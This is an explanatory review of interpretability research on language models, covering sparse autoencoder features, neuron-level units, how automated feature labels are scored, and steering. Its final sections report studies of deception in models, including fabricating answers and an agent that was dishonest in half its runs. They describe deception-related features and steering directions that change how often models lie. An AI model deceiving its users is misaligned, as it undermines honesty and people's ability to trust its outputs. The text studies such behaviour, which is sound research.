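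To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

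The Einstein latent is not atomic in this sense, but the parts don't fully replace it. "Famous German scientist" fits Max Planck just as well. On average the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck may be in the remainder. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes only with the parts, since a representation specific to Einstein would help it complete sentences about relativity. The parts are themselves latents of an SAE whose size Leask and colleagues chose, so they are no more certain to be atomic than the Einstein latent was before it was decomposed.

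These results are strong evidence against the hope that a large enough SAE would list all of a network's atomic features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 18 months and towards other levels of description. Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons, so the change is little evidence about whether definite components exist.

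### Rotated models and local factors

Comparing two SAEs for one network is simpler than comparing two networks, because separately trained networks can use different coordinates for the residual stream. McCann used nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from its own random start. An SAE trained on one copy did worse on the others than predicting the average activation every time. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the rotation that best aligned the first copy with a second. With this rotation, the SAE worked almost as well on the second copy as on the first, explaining between 85% and 99% of the variance.

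The rotations looked random. By the usual measure, the distance between a random rotation and no rotation is about $\sqrt{2d}$ in $d$ dimensions. That is 32 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, and McCann's average was within 0.1% of it. However, SAEs trained separately on the different copies had very similar decoder directions even without any correction. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should have changed those directions too. The models were also very small, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for large ones.

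If it does, the problem is milder than rotation in factor analysis, where many sets of axes fit the same data. McCann's models are more like two maps of the same country drawn with north in different directions. Features can be definite within each model, but a researcher can't copy the 512 numbers for the "French" direction from one model into another and expect them to mean the same thing there.

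Some researchers have applied factor analysis itself to activations, and with it the original problem returns. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre $\mu_k$ and ten factors of its own:

$$x = \mu_k + W_kz + \epsilon$$

A mixture of factor analysers assumes that its factors $z$ are Gaussian, so nothing in the model determines their rotation. Shafran and colleagues state this and conclude that the meaningful unit is the ten-dimensional space around a centre, not any single factor. They still had GPT-5-mini classify individual factors as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form). Neither GPT-5-mini nor the human annotators chose "no pattern" often. The ten axes were an arbitrary choice, so other axes in the same space would probably have seemed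 meaningful too.

The centres don't have this freedom, and many are easy to describe. One of Llama's regions covers movies of various genres, and another covers the word "National" in different contexts. But the boundaries of the regions depend on how many the researcher chooses. With more regions, most of Gemma's became narrow and tied to particular words, while most of Llama's still covered a broad theme at 32,000 regions.

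### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because nobody has to train them separately, so two researchers who open the same network will always find the same neurons. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do.

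Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the most ambitious case that networks have definite units. Cammarata helped to find one of the best-known examples of superposition, in which a car feature in Inception v1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. If the car feature were stored across those neurons, later neurons should recover it by combining them, but Cammarata now reports that none do. The network's last layer did look incoherent, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements, with the same network size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

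For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Much of the apparent mixing arises as neurons extend their function to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

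Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, since it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this question by grouping a neuron's activations by how other parts of the network cause and use them. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested on each token increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

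That figure comes from a single model, in which each token passes through only some of the blocks of neurons, called experts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to both works, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the increase in error at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear job, a full account of how a large model processes one token would include a great many neurons. This is more a problem for explaining the model than for naming its neurons. So far, inneratom-ai has not tested the claim about 90%.

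In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron that responds to several kinds of text can therefore still make a consistent contribution. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The meaning of a neuron's contribution also stayed roughly the same across most layers. This result is easier to assess than a count of a neuron's main jobs because the contribution is a fixed direction, although someone still has to judge whether two concepts are related.

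*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, however, found that even the neurons most important for a given concept consistently responded to other concepts, although different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes. This might be compatible with Cammarata's view if a neuron's largest activations all come from its main concept. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in AlexNet, principal components were easier to interpret than neurons and described the network more completely. This doesn't contradict Network Dissection, which compared neurons with random axes, because neurons can be much better than random axes without being the best choice.

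### Naming a definite unit

If a neuron, or a latent that appears with every random seed, is a definite unit, people who disagree about its name are disagreeing about the same thing. They can run the network on new text and check both labels against the same activations. Psychologists who argued over whether to call the fifth personality factor Culture, Intellect or Openness often couldn't do this, because they had found partly different factors.

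Identifying a unit doesn't settle what to call it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description, based on the text that activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. That description may be accurate about the neuron's inputs but omit the most useful thing to know about its output. Even "John" is ambiguous, since the neuron could be contributing the word itself or the idea of a man with that name, and these two examples don't distinguish between them. Someone could test this by checking whether the neuron activates on prompts about Jean Calvin or Johann Sebastian Bach, whose first names are forms of John.

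## How features get labels and how the labels are scored

A person could check the "John" neuron in minutes with a few prompts about Calvin and Bach. But an SAE may have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers have language models write and test the labels, a method called automated interpretation. The labels and their scores both depend on which texts the models are given.

### From texts to a label

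Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, before SAEs were common. They gave GPT-4 the texts that activated a GPT-2 neuron most strongly, with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on a set of texts. If $a$ stands for the real activations and $\hat a$ for the predicted ones, the simulation score is their correlation:

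$$\text{simulation score} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,\hat a)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(a)\,\mathrm{var}(\hat a)}}$$

Fewer than 1% of the 307,200 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions, and many SAE researchers adopted their pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. Llama 3.1 70B then read 40 passages that activated the latent, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and wrote a label.

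Researchers tested labels mainly in two ways. In detection, a scoring model reads the label and a mix of passages, and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers report the share of correct answers or the AUROC, which is the probability that the scoring model rates a random active example above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure if half of the examples are active.

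Detection and fuzzing can score the same label differently. If a latent responds to "the" only in legal documents, the label "the word 'the'" could score well in fuzzing, because it matches the right tokens, but badly in detection, because nearly every passage contains the word. When people rated how well labels fitted 700 passages, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Detection and fuzzing cost about $600 to $700 per 100,000 latents with Llama as the scoring model, and the cheapest form of simulation cost $3,600.

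Paulo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the passages. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific, but missed many of the texts that activate the latent weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of these texts but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

Researchers still follow the same basic steps. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, including $45 on scoring. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing labels. A Qwen model and a Mistral model write the labels, and each tests the other's.

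Some newer systems let a language model run experiments before it chooses a label. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-5 plays four roles, including explainer and reviewer, and starts from four candidate labels for each latent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about latents in Gemma-2-2B. Unlike a model that only reads a fixed set of activating passages, these systems can look for counterexamples.

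### Two labels with the same score

Language models often write labels that are too broad, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. The usual tests are bad at detecting this. For example, a latent might be active in 100 of a million contexts. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" matches 90 contexts, all among those 100. The label "San Francisco landmarks" matches 400, including the same 90.

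| | "Golden Gate Bridge" | "San Francisco landmarks" |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that match the label | 90 | 400 |
| Matching contexts in which the latent is active | 90 | 90 |
| Precision (share of matching contexts that are active) | 100% | 22.5% |
| Recall (share of active contexts that match) | 90% | 90% |
| Score on 50 active and 50 random inactive contexts | 95% | 95% |
| Score on 50 active and 50 near-miss contexts | 95% | 45% |

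Both labels are correct for about 45 of the 50 active contexts. The landmarks label is wrong for only 310 of the 999,900 inactive contexts, so a random sample of 50 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. A random sample would need more than 3,000 inactive contexts to include one mistake on average.

Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts in which the latent is active, $r$ the recall, and $q$ the share of inactive contexts that match the label. Then

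$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}, \qquad \text{balanced score} = \frac{r + (1-q)}{2}$$

For the landmarks label, $q$ is about 0.00031, which hardly affects the balanced score. But in the formula for precision, $q$ is more than three times as large as $\pi r$, which is 0.00009. The rarer a latent is, the more a balanced test can overstate its label's precision.

Near misses are inactive contexts that resemble the active ones, such as passages about Alcatraz or Coit Tower. The landmarks label matches all 50 of them, so all 50 count as errors and its score falls to 45%. Anyone who used the latent to find mentions of San Francisco landmarks would miss most of them, because it is inactive there, and the lower score reflects this. The score doesn't estimate the label's accuracy on ordinary text, where near misses are rare.

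Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made a similar argument to explain the disappointing results of their audit of OpenAI's labels. Their argument concerned a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". For the audit, they sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. Huang and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for activations that the labels had missed.

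Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the phrases that fitted a label did not activate the neuron, and half of what activated it did not fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to a sentence with "Thursday", but responded to one about Philadelphia. The original scores did not predict which labels did better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1), though this is less surprising given that all of them were between 0.8 and 1. The audit also depended on how Huang and colleagues read the labels, which they say "often need their own explanations". For example, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003.

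Recent work has found similar mistakes in labels for SAE latents. Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, had labelled one as third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit this label did not activate it. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. To correct such mistakes, the paper trains the labelling model on feedback about which of its labels lead to texts that activate the latent. This penalizes labels that are too broad, but a label that is too narrow could still score well, because every text written from it may activate the latent.

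Researchers can use other latents to find near misses instead of writing them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 texts on which the labelled latent is inactive but one with a similar decoder direction is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes testing whether a label can distinguish a latent from each of its close neighbours. The scoring model would compare a text that activates only the labelled latent with one that activates only the neighbour. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5.

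McCann proposes this because many latents share a label. Among 722 latents that human experts had labelled, 101 had the label "plural nouns", and 82% shared their label with at least one other latent. On average, reading a label narrowed the 722 candidates to about seven. Shared labels can all be correct, since latents in different layers may respond to plural nouns in much the same way. But "the model used its plural-noun feature" could then refer to many different latents. McCann has not yet tried the proposed score with a language model as judge.

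Most scores also don't account for how active a latent is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this on 80 artificial features whose behaviour is known exactly. Each feature has a correct label and an otherwise identical one that swaps what activates the feature strongly with what activates it moderately. A scoring rule gets full credit for rating the correct label higher and half credit for a tie, so guessing would get 50%. The paper's own rule, which accounts for activation strength, got 42 percentage points more than detection and 76 points more than a version of fuzzing. Since no rule can get more than 100%, this version of fuzzing got at most 24%, which means it rated the wrong label higher more often than the correct one.

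### Different texts, different labels

Even a careful test can only use the texts that a researcher collected. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of text matters by examining the same neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, with four collections of text. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that start with a date, and in novels it responded to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

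Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

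Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to where sentences lie in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences are close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Each collection occupies its own region, so a different collection has different sentences at its edge. Network Dissection found that neurons match concepts better than random axes do, which seems to conflict with the 80% and 82%. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of BERT's final output, and there is less reason to expect these to be special than the units inside a block, which the nonlinear function processes one at a time.

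Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the same problem in current scores for SAE latents. They changed one step of the process at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same latent's score when the step changes. An ICC of 1 means the change makes no difference to the scores, and an ICC near zero means a latent's old score is almost no help in predicting its new one. Estimates can be slightly negative. The table gives their results for Apertus-8B, the larger of the two models they used.

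| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| The random sample of activating texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Some dependence on the collection is reasonable, since a latent for programming terms should be hard to test on novels. But differences between collections can't explain the second row, where the samples came from the same collection. They also can't easily explain why the ten best-scoring latents on one general collection of web text overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. A low ICC might be partly due to the latents all being about equally easy to label, which would leave few real differences to detect. Even so, a researcher who picked the ten highest-scoring latents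 would be picking largely at random.

Averages over many latents are much more stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard detection-based score five times on one SAE, with different random seeds. The average was 0.839, and Chanin estimates that a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. However, the score could not distinguish four variants of the same type of SAE, because the differences between them were no clearer than the noise from training. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise found that the type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variance in scores. The average is therefore repeatable but of little use for choosing between similar SAEs, and a good average is weak evidence that any particular label is right.

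A label also depends on the evidence the labelling model is given. In a 2026 experiment on 40 latents from Gemma 3 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set of labels from the five texts that activated each latent most, and another from a separate network's verbal descriptions of Gemma's activations on those texts. For one latent, the label from the texts was about the print-on-demand website Redbubble, and the label from the descriptions was about online selling in general. The three texts that activated the latent most mentioned Redbubble, while the fourth seemed to come from a honey shop, which fits the broader label better. Neither label fits the seventh text, a note about a software fix, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

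Both methods scored close to chance on average. The experiment tested the labels on the sixth- to fifteenth-strongest texts, so labels based on the first five may have been too specific. Some of these latents may also have no short description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises this as a general problem, since a low score doesn't distinguish a bad label from a latent that is hard to interpret. It proposes measures of interpretability that don't need a label.

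### Missing exceptions and missing effects

A label can also fail because of how the SAE divides up the activations. Suppose a network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ for words that start with S and $w$ for the word "short", and the activation for "short" is $s + w$. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs two activations of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. If the latent for "short" instead has the direction $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$, it can represent the word alone, with an activation and penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours an SAE in which the S latent is inactive on "short".

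Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this "feature absorption" in *A is for absorption* (2025), because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one. It resembles the "blue square" latent in the comparison of SAEs of different sizes, but here the SAE doesn't need extra latents. Every "short" starts with S, so the latent for "short" can include this information without a penalty.

The obvious label for the general latent is "words that start with S", and nearly everything that activates it will fit. The exceptions are words that start with S but don't activate the latent. They are all in the inactive texts, so a model given only activating texts gets no examples of them, and a small random test will seldom include any. Someone who relied on the latent to check whether the network represents the first letter of "short" would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. A more precise label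 would have to list the exceptions, which depend on what the SAE's other latents have absorbed.

Other labels describe what activates a latent but not what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 in detection. Like the "John" neuron, it is easier to name from its effect on the output.

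Their remedy, which they presented at a conference in 2025, is to write labels from effects and score them by intervention. To score a label, they have the model generate some text normally and some with the latent's activity changed, and check how much more likely the label seems after the changed text. If $z$ is the label, $g$ a normal text and $i$ a text generated with the change, the score is

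$$S = E[\log p(z \mid i)] - E[\log p(z \mid g)]$$

where $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. A label that is four times as probable after the changed text as after the normal one adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A large enough change could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe but tell us little about the latent's usual role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between changes that alter the model's predictions by the same amount.

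Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that look meaningless judging by the inputs that activate them have an effect that can be described. Labels based on a latent's effects also scored higher than randomly assigned labels. Feldhus and Kopf list Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) among those who test labels on both inputs and outputs. Testing both seems sensible, because a latent may need one description for what activates it and another for what it causes, and both can be correct.

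### Random networks and random dictionaries

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately left out a standard correction for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for similar results in AI, where a method finds an explanation in a system that has nothing relevant to explain.

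Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for such a result in SAEs. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They trained SAEs on several versions of each of their Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model. Others had either the weights from before training or random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new list of random numbers every time it appeared, so the input contained no information about the text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 latents from each SAE.

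The fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially for the larger models. The control with random inputs scored near chance, so the test can detect when there is nothing to describe. But a good average score evidently doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

This makes sense, because a network with random weights still responds to its input. If the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and $D$ holds the feature directions, multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

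$$Wx = (WD)z$$

A random linear layer changes the features' directions, but the same sparse features are still active. If an SAE could find a feature for the word "nature" in the input, it may therefore still find one after the layer. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear networks may even make their inputs look sparser.

Defenders of SAEs reply that latents for a single token are the easiest to label. One commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, points out that a scoring model only has to look for that token. Anthropic had already tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for the rest. They concluded that training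 adds structure beyond what is in the text.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this. They used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activity and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. It rose in later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. They say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. Their result is a serious problem for the average fuzzing score as a measure of what a network has learned, but a much smaller one for SAEs. Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. For example, most of GPT-2's stable latents disappeared when its weights were random.

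In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE rather than the network. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they let the directions change during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to, at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

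They labelled 200 latents from each SAE with GPT-4o-mini and tested the labels on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts, as in the Golden Gate example. For one common type of SAE, the version with restricted directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90. Some of the restricted version's labels were fairly abstract, such as words that express kindness. The restricted version also did about as well as the trained one on a test of editing facts in the model.

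These baselines are only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, but after such a turn its cosine similarity to that feature can be about 0.6. The encoder could also learn freely, and it determines when a latent is active, which is all that a detection score depends on. The version with a random encoder is therefore the fairest comparison for labels. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for untrained responses, and it supports the conclusion that a good label score for a single latent is weak evidence.

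Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, can therefore be high even when an SAE misses most of the features. The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs.

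*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing a control to suit the claim. A random network is a good control for the claim that training produced a feature. If the claim is that the later layers produced it, a better control keeps the trained word representations and randomizes only the layers after them. But the paper calls passing such tests "a low bar", because passing can't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Two different decompositions of the same trained network could both outperform every random control.

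### Decomposing first and naming second

If two decompositions fit, there is a problem with the usual order of work, in which an SAE splits up the activations and a language model then names the parts. A researcher who wants to know what the activations represent on a particular input reads the labels of the latents that are active. This assumes that the activations determine which latents those are. Suppose an SAE has decoder directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3 = d_2 - \alpha d_1$. Then

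$$d_1 + d_2 = (1+\alpha)d_1 + d_3$$

Both sides use two latents and produce the same activations, so they can't be ranked by accuracy or by the number of active latents. But one side has the labels of latents 1 and 2, and the other has those of latents 1 and 3. Some critics call the two-step procedure incoherent because it can give the same activations two different explanations. The theorem about sparse decompositions doesn't apply, because it requires sets of directions to be linearly independent, and these three are not.

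Three latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 may be an example. They roughly satisfy the equation, and the labels for one side are about symbols, while those for the other include expressions of inability. However, $\alpha$ is only about 0.01, so $d_2$ and $d_3$ should point in almost the same direction. The example may be better evidence of inconsistent labelling than of two rival decompositions.

An SAE's encoder produces only one set of activations for each input, so there is no ambiguity in practice, but another encoder trained for the same decoder could produce a different set. A penalty on total activity can also break the tie, since the activations add up to 2 on the left and $2 + \alpha$ on the right if we ignore differences in the lengths of the directions. But this requires a reason to prefer low total activity, and many recent SAEs have no such penalty.

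Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed judging SAEs by description length, which is the number of bits needed to record the latents' activity. In an efficient code, a value with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so common values take fewer bits than rare ones. Let $\alpha$ be 1, and suppose that when latent 1 is active, its value is near 1 in half of cases and near 2 in one of every 32. Recording its value then takes 1 bit on the left side of the equation and 5 bits on the right. If everything else takes the same number of bits, the left side is 4 bits shorter and is the better explanation by this measure.

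Minimising description length also removes one incentive for SAEs to combine features. If three equally common colours and three equally common shapes vary independently, recording the colour and shape separately takes $2\log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits, the same as recording one of the nine combinations, such as "blue square" ($\log_2 9$). The sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations, but their description length is shorter only if colour and shape tend to go together (or if recording a second activation value takes extra bits).

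This is a better-motivated way to choose between decompositions, but it doesn't determine how to label the latents. Changing a label from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco landmarks" changes neither the latent's activity nor the number of bits needed to record it, so a researcher would still need the near misses to choose between the labels.

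## What changing a feature shows about its meaning

Researchers can use near misses to test a label against texts that do and don't activate a latent. They can also set the latent's activity themselves and check whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. Personality psychologists mostly can't run the equivalent test, which would mean making someone temporarily more sociable without changing anything else about them, then comparing the result with what the same person would otherwise have done.

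Let $x$ be the activations at some layer and $d$ the feature's direction, with length 1. Steering replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises the feature and a negative one lowers it. To remove the direction altogether, which researchers call ablation, they subtract however much of it $x$ contains:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

The later layers then run as usual on $x'$.

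In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Anthropic held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest normal activity. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the latent can cause the model to talk about the bridge, whereas a list of activating texts could only have shown that the two occur together. But the experiment doesn't favour the label "the bridge itself" over "the phrase 'Golden Gate Bridge'", because under either label we would expect the model to keep bringing up the bridge.

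### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour where it would otherwise have occurred. It is sufficient if raising it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise have occurred, and specific if changing it leaves other behaviour alone. Unplugging a radio stops the evening news, so the power cable is necessary for the news. But "news" would be a poor label for the cable, because plugging it in doesn't guarantee news and the radio also needs it to play music. A test of necessity can also miss a feature that matters, because if two features do the same job, removing only one may change nothing.

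*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of change in Qwen 3 4B, a small language model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons instead of rebuilding its own input. A manual search found 112 features that seemed related to deception. The experiment steered the ten that occurred most often, each in 55 to 95% of the prompts.

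| Change to the ten features | Deceptive answers that became non-deceptive | Non-deceptive answers that became deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 100% | 0% |
| Raised | 50% | 21% |

Judging by this table, the features are necessary for deception in these prompts but only weakly sufficient. The 50% casts doubt on the label, since raising "deception" features should not make half of the deceptive answers honest. Perhaps any large disturbance can make a deceptive answer honest, because the model has to stay consistent with a false story. If so, disturbance may also explain part of the 100% from lowering the features. Lowering ten unrelated features by the same amount would show how large that part is.

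Even if this control showed no effect from the unrelated features, the ten features could still represent "deception", "keeping a secret" or "playing a character who lies", because under each label we would expect lowering them to stop deceptive answers. An intervention can distinguish between two labels only if they imply different outputs for it.

### Steering too far

The effect of changing a feature can depend on the strength of the change, and can even reverse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares four directions for deception. Two come from cases in which a model deceived because it was instructed to, and two from cases in which it deceived without instruction. In each pair, one direction comes from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations during the response. A judge scored how much the model fabricated on prompts that tend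 to produce spontaneous deception, with each direction subtracted at three strengths.

| Direction subtracted | No steering | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, from the prompt | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Instructed, from the response | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous, from the prompt | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous, from the response | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
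| Six random directions | – | 4.5 to 7.0 | 4.1 to 10.5 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

At the lowest strength, all four directions reduced fabrication more than any random direction did, as expected from the label. At the highest strength, three of them had effects within the range of the random directions, and the fourth made fabrication almost six times worse. Incoherent text doesn't fully explain this increase, because at strength 1 the fourth direction had already tripled the fabrication score while the judge still rated the text 99 for coherence, compared with 100 without steering.

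A curved response would explain the reversal. If $y$ measures how strongly the model tends towards some behaviour, then for moderate pushes

$$y(x + \alpha d) \approx y(x) + \alpha\,(g \cdot d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, d^{\top}Hd$$

where $g$ holds the slopes of $y$ at $x$ and $H$ its curvatures. For a small $\alpha$ the middle term dominates, and its sign depends on whether the push is positive or negative. The last term has the same sign either way and grows faster, so a strong enough push can have an effect opposite to that of a gentle one. The gentle push is the better guide to what the feature does in ordinary use, because it keeps the activations close to values that the network normally produces. Claude's bridge latent, at ten times its normal maximum, was far outside that range.

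Strong steering also changes other features. If another feature has direction $c$, steering along $d$ changes the amount of $c$ in the activations by $\alpha\,(d \cdot c)$. With a cosine similarity of 0.2 and an $\alpha$ of 30, the change is 6. If that feature normally reaches at most 5, steering has activated it more strongly than ordinary text does, and the resulting behaviour may come from $c$ rather than $d$.

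The conclusion also depends on which outcomes researchers count. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes steering an agent that was honest in half of its runs and dishonest in the other half. The honest rate peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5 the dishonest rate fell further, but only because more runs ended in invalid output. A researcher who counted only lies would have picked the higher strength and concluded that the direction made the agent more honest.

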